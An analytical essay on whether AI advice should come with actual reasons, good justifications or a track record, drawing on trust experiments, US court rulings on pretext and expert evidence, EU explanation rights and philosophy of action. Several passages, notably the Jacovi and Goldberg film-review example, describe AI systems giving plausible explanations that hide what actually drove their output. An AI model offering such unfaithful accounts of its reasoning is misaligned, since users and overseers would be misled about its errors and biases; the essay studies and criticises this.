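People may trust a system more because it gives an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. Researchers test this with *placebic* explanations, which sound like reasons but give the user no information, such as "this nodule is malignant because the system has analysed it". Hatherley and colleagues cite a study which found that people can report about as much trust in a system with placebic explanations as in one with real explanations. This finding is about reported trust, and doesn't show that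 people would make equally good decisions with either kind of explanation.

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, found that people who saw a language model's responses one at a time trusted them about equally, whatever type of explanation came with them. When people ranked several responses side by side, they preferred those with explanations, especially explanations written after the answer, but false explanations lowered their trust. Perhaps a false explanation is easier to recognise next to a better one, but a user who gets only one response has nothing to compare it with.

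Jurors are in a similar position when an expert witness explains evidence they can't assess. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three experiments with 1,853 people who read a summary of a murder trial. An expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door belonged to the defendant. Participants gave a verdict and rated, from 1 to 7, how knowledgeable the expert was and how satisfying the explanation was.

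For each extra point of satisfaction, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.88 times as high in the first experiment, 1.53 times in the second and 1.44 times in the third. With a ratio of 1.88, if jurors who gave one rating had a 50% chance of voting guilty, those whose rating was one point higher would have a 65% chance. Jurors thought an expert with a doctorate knew more than one with a bachelor's degree, but the doctorate had no significant effect on verdicts in any experiment.

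These odds don't show that satisfying explanations caused guilty verdicts. Jurors gave their verdicts first, so those who voted guilty may have judged testimony more favorably because it supported their verdict. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore wrote two versions of the testimony, with the same conclusion and the same basis for it. The expert spoke clearly and confidently in one version, and hesitantly in the other, often saying "like".

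Jurors who read the clear version rated the expert's knowledge 0.35 points higher, although both versions contained the same evidence. Judging expertise from delivery in this way is very close to Goldman's indirect argumentative justification. But the clear version didn't significantly change the verdicts overall. Gittings and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which clear delivery raised perceived expertise and jurors who saw more expertise voted guilty more often. The researchers varied only the delivery, so leaning toward a guilty verdict could instead have led jurors to rate the expert more highly.

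The expert reached the same conclusion in every version, so the experiments can't show whether jurors would be better at rejecting a mistaken expert who explained things badly.

On this evidence, an explanation prompts people to check advice when the check is quick and they know how to do it, for example by comparing a circuit board with a picture, noticing a contradiction or seeing that a conclusion doesn't follow. Otherwise they seem to treat the explanation mostly as a sign that the source is competent, and they accept more advice without getting much better at rejecting mistakes. As a partial exception, Palod and colleagues found that participants who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones.

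### Varying faithfulness and quality separately

None of these experiments varied an explanation's faithfulness separately from the quality of its reasons. Sharma and colleagues came closest, but they didn't fully separate the two, because a false explanation can both misdescribe the system and give people a worse reason to believe the answer. Senoner and colleagues compared heat maps with no heat maps, so their results don't show whether people benefited from learning what had influenced the system or just from being shown the right place to look.

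Researchers could test whether heat maps help doctors by showing what influenced the network or by letting them check its verdict. They would give doctors the same verdicts from one network with different maps. Some maps would show what had actually influenced the network, and others would come from a radiologist who marked the most suspicious part of the scan without knowing how the network worked. Both kinds of map would need to point sometimes to strong evidence of a lesion and sometimes to weak evidence. If Fok and Weld are right, how well doctors judged each verdict would depend on whether the marked area let them check it, not on who or what had marked it.

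The researchers could then ask the doctors how accurate the network would be at another hospital. Suppose the network had been responding to a label in the corner of the image that happened to be more common on scans with lesions. A faithful map would show this, and the doctors would have reason to expect more mistakes at a hospital with different labels. The radiologist's map would show them a real lesion, so they would not learn that the network relied on the label.

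## When do courts and regulators require the actual reasons?

Courts want explanations for more than one purpose, so their rules differ. On some questions, a court will uphold a decision if there is any good reason for it, but on others it will reject a decision despite a good reason for it, because the reason came too late or wasn't the real one.

### The right result for the wrong reason

Suppose a trial judge dismisses a lawsuit because she thinks the claimant sued too late. The appeal court finds that she misread the deadline, but also that the law gives nobody a right to sue over this kind of loss. It will normally uphold the dismissal, because sending the case back just so the judge could reach the same result on better grounds would be wasteful. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) calls this a settled rule.

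An appeal court can uphold a decision on a legal ground the trial judge didn't give because it can assess the argument for itself, much as anyone who can multiply can check the factors of 8051. The argument can be correct even if the trial judge never thought of it. But if the result depends on a fact that only a jury may decide, and no jury has decided it, the appeal court can't decide it in the jury's place.

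Appeal courts don't usually ask whether a judge's written reasons are why she actually decided as she did. She may have decided first and found the legal argument later. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court objected to lawyers questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision, and compared it to questioning a judge.

Bribery is an exception. Thomas Maloney, a judge in Illinois, went to prison for taking bribes from defendants. William Bracy, who hadn't bribed him, was sentenced to death in his court. Bracy argued that Maloney had been harsh on people who didn't pay, to make his leniency towards those who did look less suspicious. In *Bracy v. Gramley* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed him to seek evidence for this. Maloney could have given a sound legal reason for every ruling without answering the complaint. Many of a trial judge's decisions could reasonably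 go either way, and an appeal court that reads only the stated reasons can't tell whether the judge always chose the way that hurt the defendant.

### Agencies and the grounds they gave

Courts may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that this is unusual, since the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and appeal courts do the same with lower courts' decisions.

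The rule comes from a dispute over a company that owned water, gas and electricity businesses. Its managers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to approve a reorganisation plan. While the SEC considered successive plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares. The SEC accepted that they had acted honestly and paid a fair price. But it approved the plan only on condition that they gave up those shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, while other holders of preferred shares got stock in the new company. The SEC said it was merely applying principles that courts had laid down for people in positions of trust.

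The Supreme Court replied that courts had laid down no such principle. The SEC then argued that it knew from long experience that managers have enough control over the timing of a reorganisation to justify a strict ban. The Court agreed that Congress had given the SEC power to act on such grounds. But the SEC hadn't done so, and the Court said it had to judge the SEC by what it did, "not by what it might have done".

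An appeal court can replace one legal argument with another because deciding legal questions is its job. But whether to ban such purchases was a policy question that Congress had left to the SEC. If the judges had upheld the order because they found the new argument convincing, they would have been making that policy choice themselves. The Court added that judges can't review a decision unless they know what considerations it was based on.

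Justice Hugo Black dissented. He thought the SEC's grounds were clear enough and that the Court was only making it reword its opinion. Later events gave him some support. When the case returned to the Court in 1947, Justice Murphy wrote in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* that the SEC had "recast its rationale" and reached the same result. This time the Court upheld the SEC's decision as the product of the agency's experience.

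The second round still served a purpose. An agency's lawyers look for the best argument for whatever it did. Their argument shows that the decision can be defended, but not that the agency would have made it on that basis. In the second round, the SEC itself had to consider the argument and could have changed its mind. It also had to adopt the argument as its own policy, which other companies could then read and dispute.

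Under *Chenery*, courts judge an agency's action by the reasons officials put on record when they acted, but those officials could have written down one reason while acting on another.

### A reasonable explanation that wasn't the real one

The Supreme Court faced that problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask every household about citizenship in the 2020 census. According to BloombergQuint's *Supreme Court Issues Mixed Decision on Census Question*, he said the Justice Department wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects racial minorities at the polls. But there was evidence that he had decided long before the Justice Department's letter arrived, and that he had asked for the letter himself.

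SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) reports that the Supreme Court found the decision to ask about citizenship on the census violated neither the Constitution's census clause nor the Census Act. But the Court held that the trial court was right to send the decision back to the department, because the evidence didn't match the Secretary's explanation. The vote was five to four. Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) says the stated rationale was reasonable and reasonably explained, but failed because it was contrived.

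A reasonable explanation wasn't enough because Ross was explaining how he had used a public power. Whether an official has used a power properly depends partly on his purpose, and a good argument that he didn't act on can't show what that was. Such an argument also makes it harder for opponents to challenge his decision. Even if they had shown that the Voting Rights Act didn't require the data, they wouldn't have addressed Ross's real reason. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, in a passage quoted in The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019), that agencies must give genuine reasons that courts and the interested public can scrutinise, and that accepting contrived ones "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise".

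The ruling is narrow. The Court contrasts this case with the typical one, where an agency has both stated and unstated reasons (passage reproduced in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'*, 2019). Here the only stated reason seemed invented. Zaman and Srivastava similarly say that a chain of thought that leaves something out is incomplete but not necessarily false.

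Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back* quotes his warning that this opened "a Pandora's box of pretext-based challenges". His concern was reasonable, since officials often have mixed motives, and the experiments on choice blindness suggest that they may not know all of them. But the Court didn't need to know all of Ross's motives, because the documents showed that the decision came before the request. The request therefore can't have led to the decision, just as last year's scan can't have led the radiologist to a verdict she had already reached.

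Justice Stephen Breyer and three colleagues would have gone further and held the decision unlawful even if Ross was sincere, because the evidence indicated that the question would produce less accurate data. A court can consider that objection without knowing the motives, because it concerns the rationale itself. The 2020 census went ahead without the question.

### What an expert witness has to show

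Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. Since December 2023, it has required the side calling an expert to show the judge that four things are more likely than not. The testimony will help the jury or judge to decide the facts. It rests on sufficient facts or data. It is the product of reliable principles and methods. And the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, so the amendment put the standard of proof into the text. (Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, was also the trial judge who found that Ross's explanation was a pretext.)

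Taken literally, the word "product" in Rule 702 requires that the method led the expert to the opinion, not just that it supports the opinion. In practice, judges mostly look for gaps between the method and the conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied in part on studies in which infant mice had received massive doses, and they didn't explain how those results applied to an adult with much less exposure. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude their opinions, because judges needn't admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it").

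In *Hoffman v. Ford Motor Company* (2012), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an expert who kept his conclusion but changed his reasons. Erica Hoffman was paralysed when the car she was riding in rolled over in Colorado and threw her out. Her family said she had been wearing her seatbelt and that a defect had let the buckle spring open. Their expert, an engineer, dropped 18 similar buckles onto a pad 97 times, then dropped two of them at various angles another 95 times. The lowest acceleration that opened a buckle was 124 g (124 times the acceleration due to gravity).

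He acknowledged that he then had to show that a buckle could experience such accelerations in a real rollover. In his report before the trial, he used data from crashes in which the car stays level. At the trial, he relied instead on another expert's estimate of the accelerations on a car's structure as it rolls. Ford's expert had measurements from buckles:

| What was measured or estimated | Acceleration |
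|---|---|
| Lowest acceleration that opened a buckle in the engineer's tests | 124 g |
| Buckle in level crashes, vertical (engineer's report) | could exceed 200 g |
| Car's main structure in a rollover (estimate used at trial) | "couple hundred" g |
| Buckle in Ford's rollover test, highest vertical reading | 41 g |
| Buckle in Ford's drop tests, highest vertical reading | 70 g |

The jury put the family's losses at $18 million and Ford's share of the blame at 25%, so Ford owed $4.5 million. The appeal court reversed this by two votes to one and ordered judgment for Ford.

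The court based its decision on the missing scientific connection, not on the engineer's change of rationale. It said that letting him testify might have been a harmless error if his new reasoning at trial had fixed the fault in his report, but the new reasoning had the same fault. He admitted that the acceleration of a car's frame can grow or shrink on its way to the buckle, and he had no figures for what reached the base of the seat. So an expert may be able to rescue an opinion with reasons that he didn't originally have, as long as those reasons support it and the other side has no separate objection, such as unfair surprise.

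A juror might still have found the change suspicious. An expert who keeps his conclusion after losing his original reason for it looks a little like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, and Ford had accused him of designing his tests to prove his theory. The court didn't need to decide whether the accusation was true, because it could see which data he had used and which he hadn't. He knew of two rollover tests with readings from the buckle, and neither had shown one as high as he needed. He said that manufacturers or their consultants had run them to defend lawsuits, and that the reports left out details another researcher would need. The court replied that he hadn't shown level crashes were a sound substitute.

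Judge Monroe McKay dissented because he thought the trial judge was entitled to let the jury hear the engineer and leave Ford to expose the weaknesses through cross-examination. The decision isn't binding precedent, but the trial judge had called those weaknesses a matter of "weight, not the admissibility", the approach the 2023 amendment was meant to correct.

Experts now also leave records of how they wrote their opinions. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a fatal explosion in Houston, in which an engineer hired by 3M handed over about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history. The pages included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury gave 3M 30% of the blame in a $61.5 million verdict, though it is unclear how much the chat history contributed. The request suggests that the engineer's conclusion came before his arguments.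 Each argument could still have been sound, but a juror who can't assess engineering arguments has good reason to want to know how he reached his conclusion.

In a separate case against Shell, a federal magistrate judge ordered one side to hand over its expert's AI prompts, reasoning that an expert's methodology is open to inspection. The order is on hold while another judge reviews it.

### When the expert is a machine

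A radiologist who testifies that a doctor missed a cancer has to satisfy Rule 702, but it's unclear whether the rule applies when a lawyer submits, without an expert, a printout on which the nodule network classified last year's scan as "malignant". A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* mentions an AI diagnostic report like this one as an example of what the new rule would cover.

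Under the draft in Furman's report, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. The accompanying note says that judges should usually exclude an output when nobody can explain how the system reached it, but that a party may overcome this problem by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. A good track record could therefore substitute for an explanation of how the system reached its result. The judge would also consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand, which might reveal that a network depends on one hospital's labels. An attached paragraph about irregular borders wouldn't help meet this standard without evidence that the network was reliable.

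The committee compares this to testimony from experience. An earlier official note on Rule 702 says that witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how it leads them to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. The radiologist might not satisfy a judge by saying "It looked like the malignant ones I've seen" unless she could also say how often such judgments had proved right. As Nguyen would predict, she may be tempted to talk about the border instead.

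The committee wants to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702's reliability requirements by submitting a system's output without an expert. It is also concerned that the other side can't cross-examine a machine. The American Association for Justice said the proposal could apply to routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and other critics worried about the cost of hiring technical experts.

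Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025, but in May 2026 it declined to recommend adoption and rewrote the draft for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The experts the committee consulted in October struggled to say what counts as "AI-generated", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

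### Automated decisions about a person

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the information must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result.

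A list of sensible reasons for refusing credit wouldn't meet this standard if the system hadn't used them. The Court also said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the customer has to be able to understand the explanation. The company doesn't have to disclose everything, and it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to what Mayne and colleagues measured when they tested whether explanations help observers predict a model's next answer. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

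The ruling makes sense because she needs the explanation to contest the decision, which the GDPR also lets her do. If the system marked her down for someone else's unpaid bill, she can correct the record only if she knows that the bill counted against her. A plausible explanation that cited her income instead would lead her to dispute the wrong thing.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, when an organisation based the decision on the output of a system the Act classes as high-risk. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and it isn't clear how much people can use Article 86 before then.

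This right also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Suppose a bank employee turns down a loan because the system gave the applicant a low score, then sends her a letter saying her income was too low for the amount she wanted. That may be true and a good reason to refuse. But if the employee would have approved the same application with a higher score, the letter leaves out the system's role, and she won't know that she needs to challenge the score.

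## Should AI advice come with its actual reasons, good reasons or a track record?

When a bank uses an AI system to decide on a loan and refuses it, a good reason can show that the refusal was right. The applicant would need the system's actual reasons to know what might get her approved next time, and its track record to know how often it is right about people like her. Philosophers and lawyers who write about AI disagree about which of these its users should insist on.

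### Good reasons for a decision

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, favour good reasons. They draw on the philosophy of action, which distinguishes a *motivating reason*, which moves somebody to act, from a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of acting whether or not it moved anybody. In their example, John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the donation service will test it and tell him the result. He could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk, but he couldn't be bothered. His motivating reason explains what he did, but the normative reasons favoured going to the doctor.

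A process explanation tries to supply motivating reasons, while a rationale supplies normative ones. The argument for preferring normative reasons goes roughly like this:

1. People can reasonably trust something they don't understand. They have taken paracetamol for decades, though researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain.
2. Understanding something doesn't guarantee trust. Imagine a simple, transparent program that ranks patients for organ transplants by all the right factors, but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less.
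3. Nobody can get motivating reasons out of large neural networks, and methods such as LIME and SHAP only appear to provide them.
4. People can give normative reasons for a system's decisions, and these reasons are what show whether the decisions are acceptable.

Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works. They call a model justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms.

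The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because whether a decision is acceptable can depend on how the system made it. Suppose a system ranks 100 people who need a kidney. Fifty are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. The system ranks all the white patients first and Tom, a Black patient, 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, but they allow that it might be fair if the system had drawn lots and produced this order by chance. The ranking is the same either way, so nobody could tell from it alone whether Tom has been wronged.

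They also imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses more illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues can accommodate such cases, since they say a justification may examine the process as well as the outcome, but somebody then has to find out what the process was.

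They don't want a justification for every output. Nobody needs one for each prediction of a share-trading program, but a patient who is refused scarce treatment may have a right to one. In cases between these, people could apply for one. They see this as a right to a justification, not an explanation. MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)* summarises a related argument by Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg that a general right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

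### From an acceptable decision to a true claim

Unlike a place in a kidney queue, which can be fair or unfair, the claim "this nodule is malignant" is true or false, and an ethical justification for using the network doesn't make it more likely to be true. One of Babic and colleagues' own examples is a system that predicts when a patient will die. They reasonably ask whether doctors should give patients this information, but the answer doesn't show whether the prediction is right. Only the other half of their condition, that the model must be reliable, bears on that.

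Someone could extend their view to factual claims by treating evidence as the normative reason for a belief. The irregular border would then support "malignant" just as medical need supports a place in the queue. But people without medical training can't see whether a border is irregular, though they can discuss whether a hospital should treat the sickest patients first. Listeners who can't check the evidence would still have to depend mainly on the reliability of the expert or AI system.

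Advice often combines a factual claim with a decision. "You should have a biopsy" depends on how likely the nodule is to be malignant and on how much risk and discomfort it's worth accepting to find out. The patient may have to take the probability on trust, but he can discuss whether the biopsy is worth the risk and discomfort. A language model's paragraph about the nodule's border doesn't address that question. Babic and colleagues are sceptical about automating justifications because they think people should do the moral reasoning.

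### What would change the answer?

Two of the same authors, Babic and Cohen (2023), had earlier criticized programs that are supposed to give a system's actual reasons but don't. In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, they argue that people want explanations so that they can plan, review decisions and assign blame or praise, and that all of this requires the reasons that really produced the decision. Many different explanations would fit a system's output equally well, and the one that a method like LIME supplies may have nothing to do with how the system reached its decision. They call such methods "insincere-by-design".

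People need to know the actual reasons for a decision to plan around it. In an example from Hatherley and colleagues, a manager rejects a proposal to improve the company's computer systems, saying that there isn't enough money. This is true, so it is a good justification, and anyone with access to the accounts can check it. But he actually rejected the proposal because he was worried about what the changes would do to his own job. If the staff spend three months finding the money, he will still refuse. The stated reason shows that the refusal was right at the time, but it doesn't help anyone predict what would change it.

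An explanation can mislead in this way even when it is accurate for the case at hand. Babic and colleagues point out that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's system approves applicants who score at least 65 points. Each £1,000 of income adds 2 points up to £30,000, and nothing after that. Steve earns £28,000 and scores 56. An explanation fitted closely to his case would correctly show that an extra £1,000 adds 2 points. He needs 9 more points, so he would conclude that he must earn £4,500 more. But his score will reach 60 at £30,000 and then stop rising, so no pay rise will get him the loan.

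Fitted explanations can also fail more badly than this. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof that widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. In a 2025 review of Babic and Cohen's article for the law journal Jotwell, Nicholson Price describes a prisoner who is refused parole and hears a plausible reason that may not be the real one, so he can't tell what to do differently before his next hearing. Price adds that people who compare their explanations may find that the system seems to have judged them by different rules, which would damage trust in it.

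This is a strong argument against using unfaithful reasons to plan, but it doesn't show that people need an explanation. Price mentions a suggestion that people try out many possibilities on the system itself. If the bank let Steve enter different incomes and debts, he would soon discover that earning more won't help and that paying off a credit card might. He could then plan without knowing how the system works, as long as the bank didn't replace it before he reapplied.

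Babic and Cohen instead propose using *interpretable* models, such as short decision trees, which are simple enough for people to follow. These can be less accurate. If an opaque network is right about 94% of scans and the best interpretable model about 90%, a hospital that chooses the interpretable one will misjudge 40 more patients in every thousand. Those patients might reasonably prefer the network. Price thinks that understanding is essential where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, but that performance should perhaps come first in many medical systems. So even critics of post hoc explanations can accept some AI advice without its actual reasons, though they hold more firmly that nobody should present other reasons as the actual ones.

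### When the hidden reason is itself the wrong

The manager's motive was selfish, but he was right to refuse if the company couldn't afford the work. In a discrimination case, by contrast, the hidden reason makes the decision wrong. Suppose an employer tells a woman she was rejected because she lacks a certificate. She may indeed lack it, and that may be a good reason to reject her. But if the employer hires men without the certificate, the stated reason doesn't answer her complaint that she was treated differently.

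Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that judges whether film reviews are favourable and highlights a few words to explain each verdict. One reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it was so short. The system wrongly classes this review as negative because of the word "Iran", and would have classed it as positive if the film had been about Hawaii. But its developers trained it to highlight the sorts of words that people give as reasons, and people avoid giving a country as a reason. So it highlights "disappointed", and the bias looks like an innocent mistake.

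Jacovi and Goldberg object more generally to making plausibility a goal. People give explanations for many purposes, including teaching and persuading, but someone who asks an AI system to explain itself wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg think that giving convincing explanations for wrong answers too turns a system's honest mistakes into something more like lies.

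This objection applies to explanations that developers optimise to convince people, and much less to reasons that a listener can check. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves propose a system that gives reasons found afterwards and presents them as such. It judges the whole text, selects some words, and then checks that it would reach the same verdict from those words alone. A reader learns that the words support the verdict and has no reason to think they produced it.

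Honest labelling wouldn't expose the bias against films about Iran, though. The word "disappointed" could easily pass the check, and the design isn't meant to show everything that influenced the verdict. To find discrimination, someone has to compare decisions, as Matton and colleagues did with the two nursing candidates. An employer can run such a test without understanding the model, but a rejected applicant can't run it with only her own letter.

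### Trusting the record

The case for a track record rests on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a patient can be justified in believing a reliable network's output even if nobody can explain it to him.

The philosopher Juan Durán has developed this idea for computers under the name *computational reliabilism*. According to Oh, Durán lists three kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable: technical (how well engineers have designed, built and maintained it), scientific (whether it implements accepted theories and how experts assess it) and social (how scientific communities come to accept it). A record in this sense includes more than a count of correct answers. For example, if an engineer updates the network, the old count may no longer apply, and someone who knows what changed can judge whether it does.

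Medicine already works partly like this. Babic and colleagues, citing a 2019 article by Alex John London on accuracy and explainability in medical AI, say that people's trust in drugs comes more from the institutions that develop and test them than from understanding how the drugs work. That trust depends on large clinical trials, but also on the reputation of the regulator that approves the drug. If the public believed that the US Food and Drug Administration had no interest in patients' safety, its approval would do little to make people trust a drug.

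A patient usually has to take an AI system's record on trust, just like a hospital's figures for its radiologists. It helps if an independent body has counted the results, because the count then doesn't depend on anyone's wish to defend the verdict on that patient.

### Cases unlike the ones in the record

A record is an average, and it may not apply to the case in front of the listener. Suppose a hospital tests a network on 1,000 scans. It is right about 95% of the 900 that came from an ordinary scanner and 70% of the 100 that came from an unusual one, so

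accuracy = (855 + 70) / 1,000 = 92.5%.

A patient whose scan came from the unusual machine should be about 70% confident in the verdict, but he will be far more confident if he hears only the overall figure. He can avoid this mistake only if someone has realised that the type of scanner matters.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held back for testing, but heat maps showed that they were relying partly on the edges of the images and on radiographers' left and right markers. When the researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The positive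 and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so the networks could use details of the source to predict the diagnosis. Their performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

Here, a faithful explanation would have warned anyone who knew that markers have nothing to do with infections. A better track record would have helped too, since tests at other hospitals revealed the fault. Oh and Jin also consider a fault that no such test would reveal. Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones when they are X-rayed, and a network responds to their position instead of their lungs. If position and illness go together at every hospital where anyone can test it, this network will produce the same results as one that recognises the disease, and further tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two. A sick patient who lay like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but we are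 assuming that none turns up. Researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward that puts all its patients in the same position.

They would think of doing this only if they suspected that position mattered, and a faithful explanation could give them the idea. While the pattern lasts, a patient loses nothing by trusting the network. But if a hospital changes how it positions people, the network could become unreliable, and its track record, accurate until then, would not show the risk.

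Track records are also less useful for new kinds of claims. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, consider AI systems that do research on their own. If these systems start to produce new knowledge, or understand an important subject better than people do, nobody will have known answers to check their claims against. Marchal and colleagues think evaluators will then have to assess the quality of the process, including whether the reasoning is consistent and the claims are testable.

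They therefore want such systems to have both proven competence and an audit trail. A system would explain on request how it reached its conclusion, which tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and what would overturn the conclusion. The trail would have to be faithful, and they acknowledge that present chains of thought fall short of this. They also include plausibility among the qualities that evaluators should look for. An evaluator can sensibly ask whether a new hypothesis fits what scientists already know, but a developer who rewards a system for sounding plausible creates the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

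### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin argue that even if a network were highly reliable and its explanation perfectly faithful, people couldn't learn from the explanation how the disease works. Researchers test reliability by comparing the network's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither test compares the way the network works with the way the disease works.

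Better scores on both tests wouldn't help, because two models can make identical predictions by different means. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions with a system of circles moving on other circles around the Earth. With enough circles, such a system can match the observed positions as closely as anyone likes. A faithful explanation of the system would describe these circles accurately, even though the planets don't move that way.

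Oh and Jin accept that a good track record can justify believing a prediction, so a patient may trust a reliable network that classifies her nodule as malignant. They object only to claims about causes and mechanisms. If a faithful heat map shows that the network responded to blood vessels beside the nodule, a researcher may not conclude that those vessels play a part in the cancer. She has a hypothesis that she can compare with existing theory and test by experiment, much as the mathematicians in Duede's example still had to prove their conjecture about knots. In his earlier paper, Oh was more optimistic about what scientists can learn from post hoc explanations, but he still required them to test the results against the world.

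This also limits how much actual reasons can help a doctor. "The network responded to the border" supports the verdict only if she already knows that irregular borders are a sign of cancer. If she doesn't know what that feature means, a faithful explanation gives her no reason to trust the verdict beyond the network's record. In the X-ray study, the heat maps showed the networks' use of the markers and of the lungs in the same way, and it took knowledge of radiology to see that using the markers was a mistake and using the lungs was not.

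### Do critics hold AI to a higher standard than people?

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations in medicine as one useful tool among several. They note that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and they cite a study in which post hoc explanations helped people predict how a system's output would change with its input. They suggest combining these explanations with information about who designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and where it tends to fail. To keep doctors from accepting the system's diagnoses too readily, a hospital could make them record their own diagnosis before they see the system's, or wait 30 seconds for it.

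They then ask why AI should have to meet a standard that human experts don't. Experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments, and can be biased or encourage too much confidence, yet people rely on them even in medicine. Babic and colleagues also compare the human mind to a black box. If a patient may believe a radiologist who misdescribes her own thinking, it seems inconsistent to reject a network because its explanation is only approximate.

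Critics could reply that some AI explanations are worse than approximate. Hatherley and colleagues themselves report a study in which post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. If a method can produce such an explanation for any output, its explanations are no better as evidence than the press officer's paragraph. Radiologists would presumably find it harder to explain a random diagnosis, at least if they had to point to something on the scan.

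Another reply is that people understand human errors better than AI errors. A patient who believes a radiologist's unfaithful explanation is mistaken about how she reached her verdict, but he still knows something about how radiologists go wrong. They get tired, overlook faint shadows and see what they expect to see, but they don't diagnose an infection from the letter that marks the left side of the image. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people attribute human intentions to AI systems, though the systems may not work in a human-like way. An AI system's unfaithful explanation about lungs would encourage this mistake, because it would lead a doctor to expect the system to make the errors of someone who looks at lungs.

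This reply has some merit, but it supports a stricter standard only where people know more about the human than about the AI. The Plymouth doctors were often wrong about what had influenced their prescriptions, and their patients had no way to know. A hospital can also test a network in ways it can't test a radiologist. It can run the network on ten thousand old scans overnight, or show it the same scan twice with only the marker changed. After enough such tests, the hospital might understand the network's errors better than the errors of its own staff.

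Babic and colleagues explain the double standard differently. In their view, people want to know each other's motives so that they can decide whom to trust in future, and they carry this habit over to machines, which don't have motives in the same sense and are simply useful or not. But users have a similar practical reason to want to know what a network responds to, because it helps them predict when the network will go wrong, just as knowing that the manager fears for his job helps his staff predict his next refusal.

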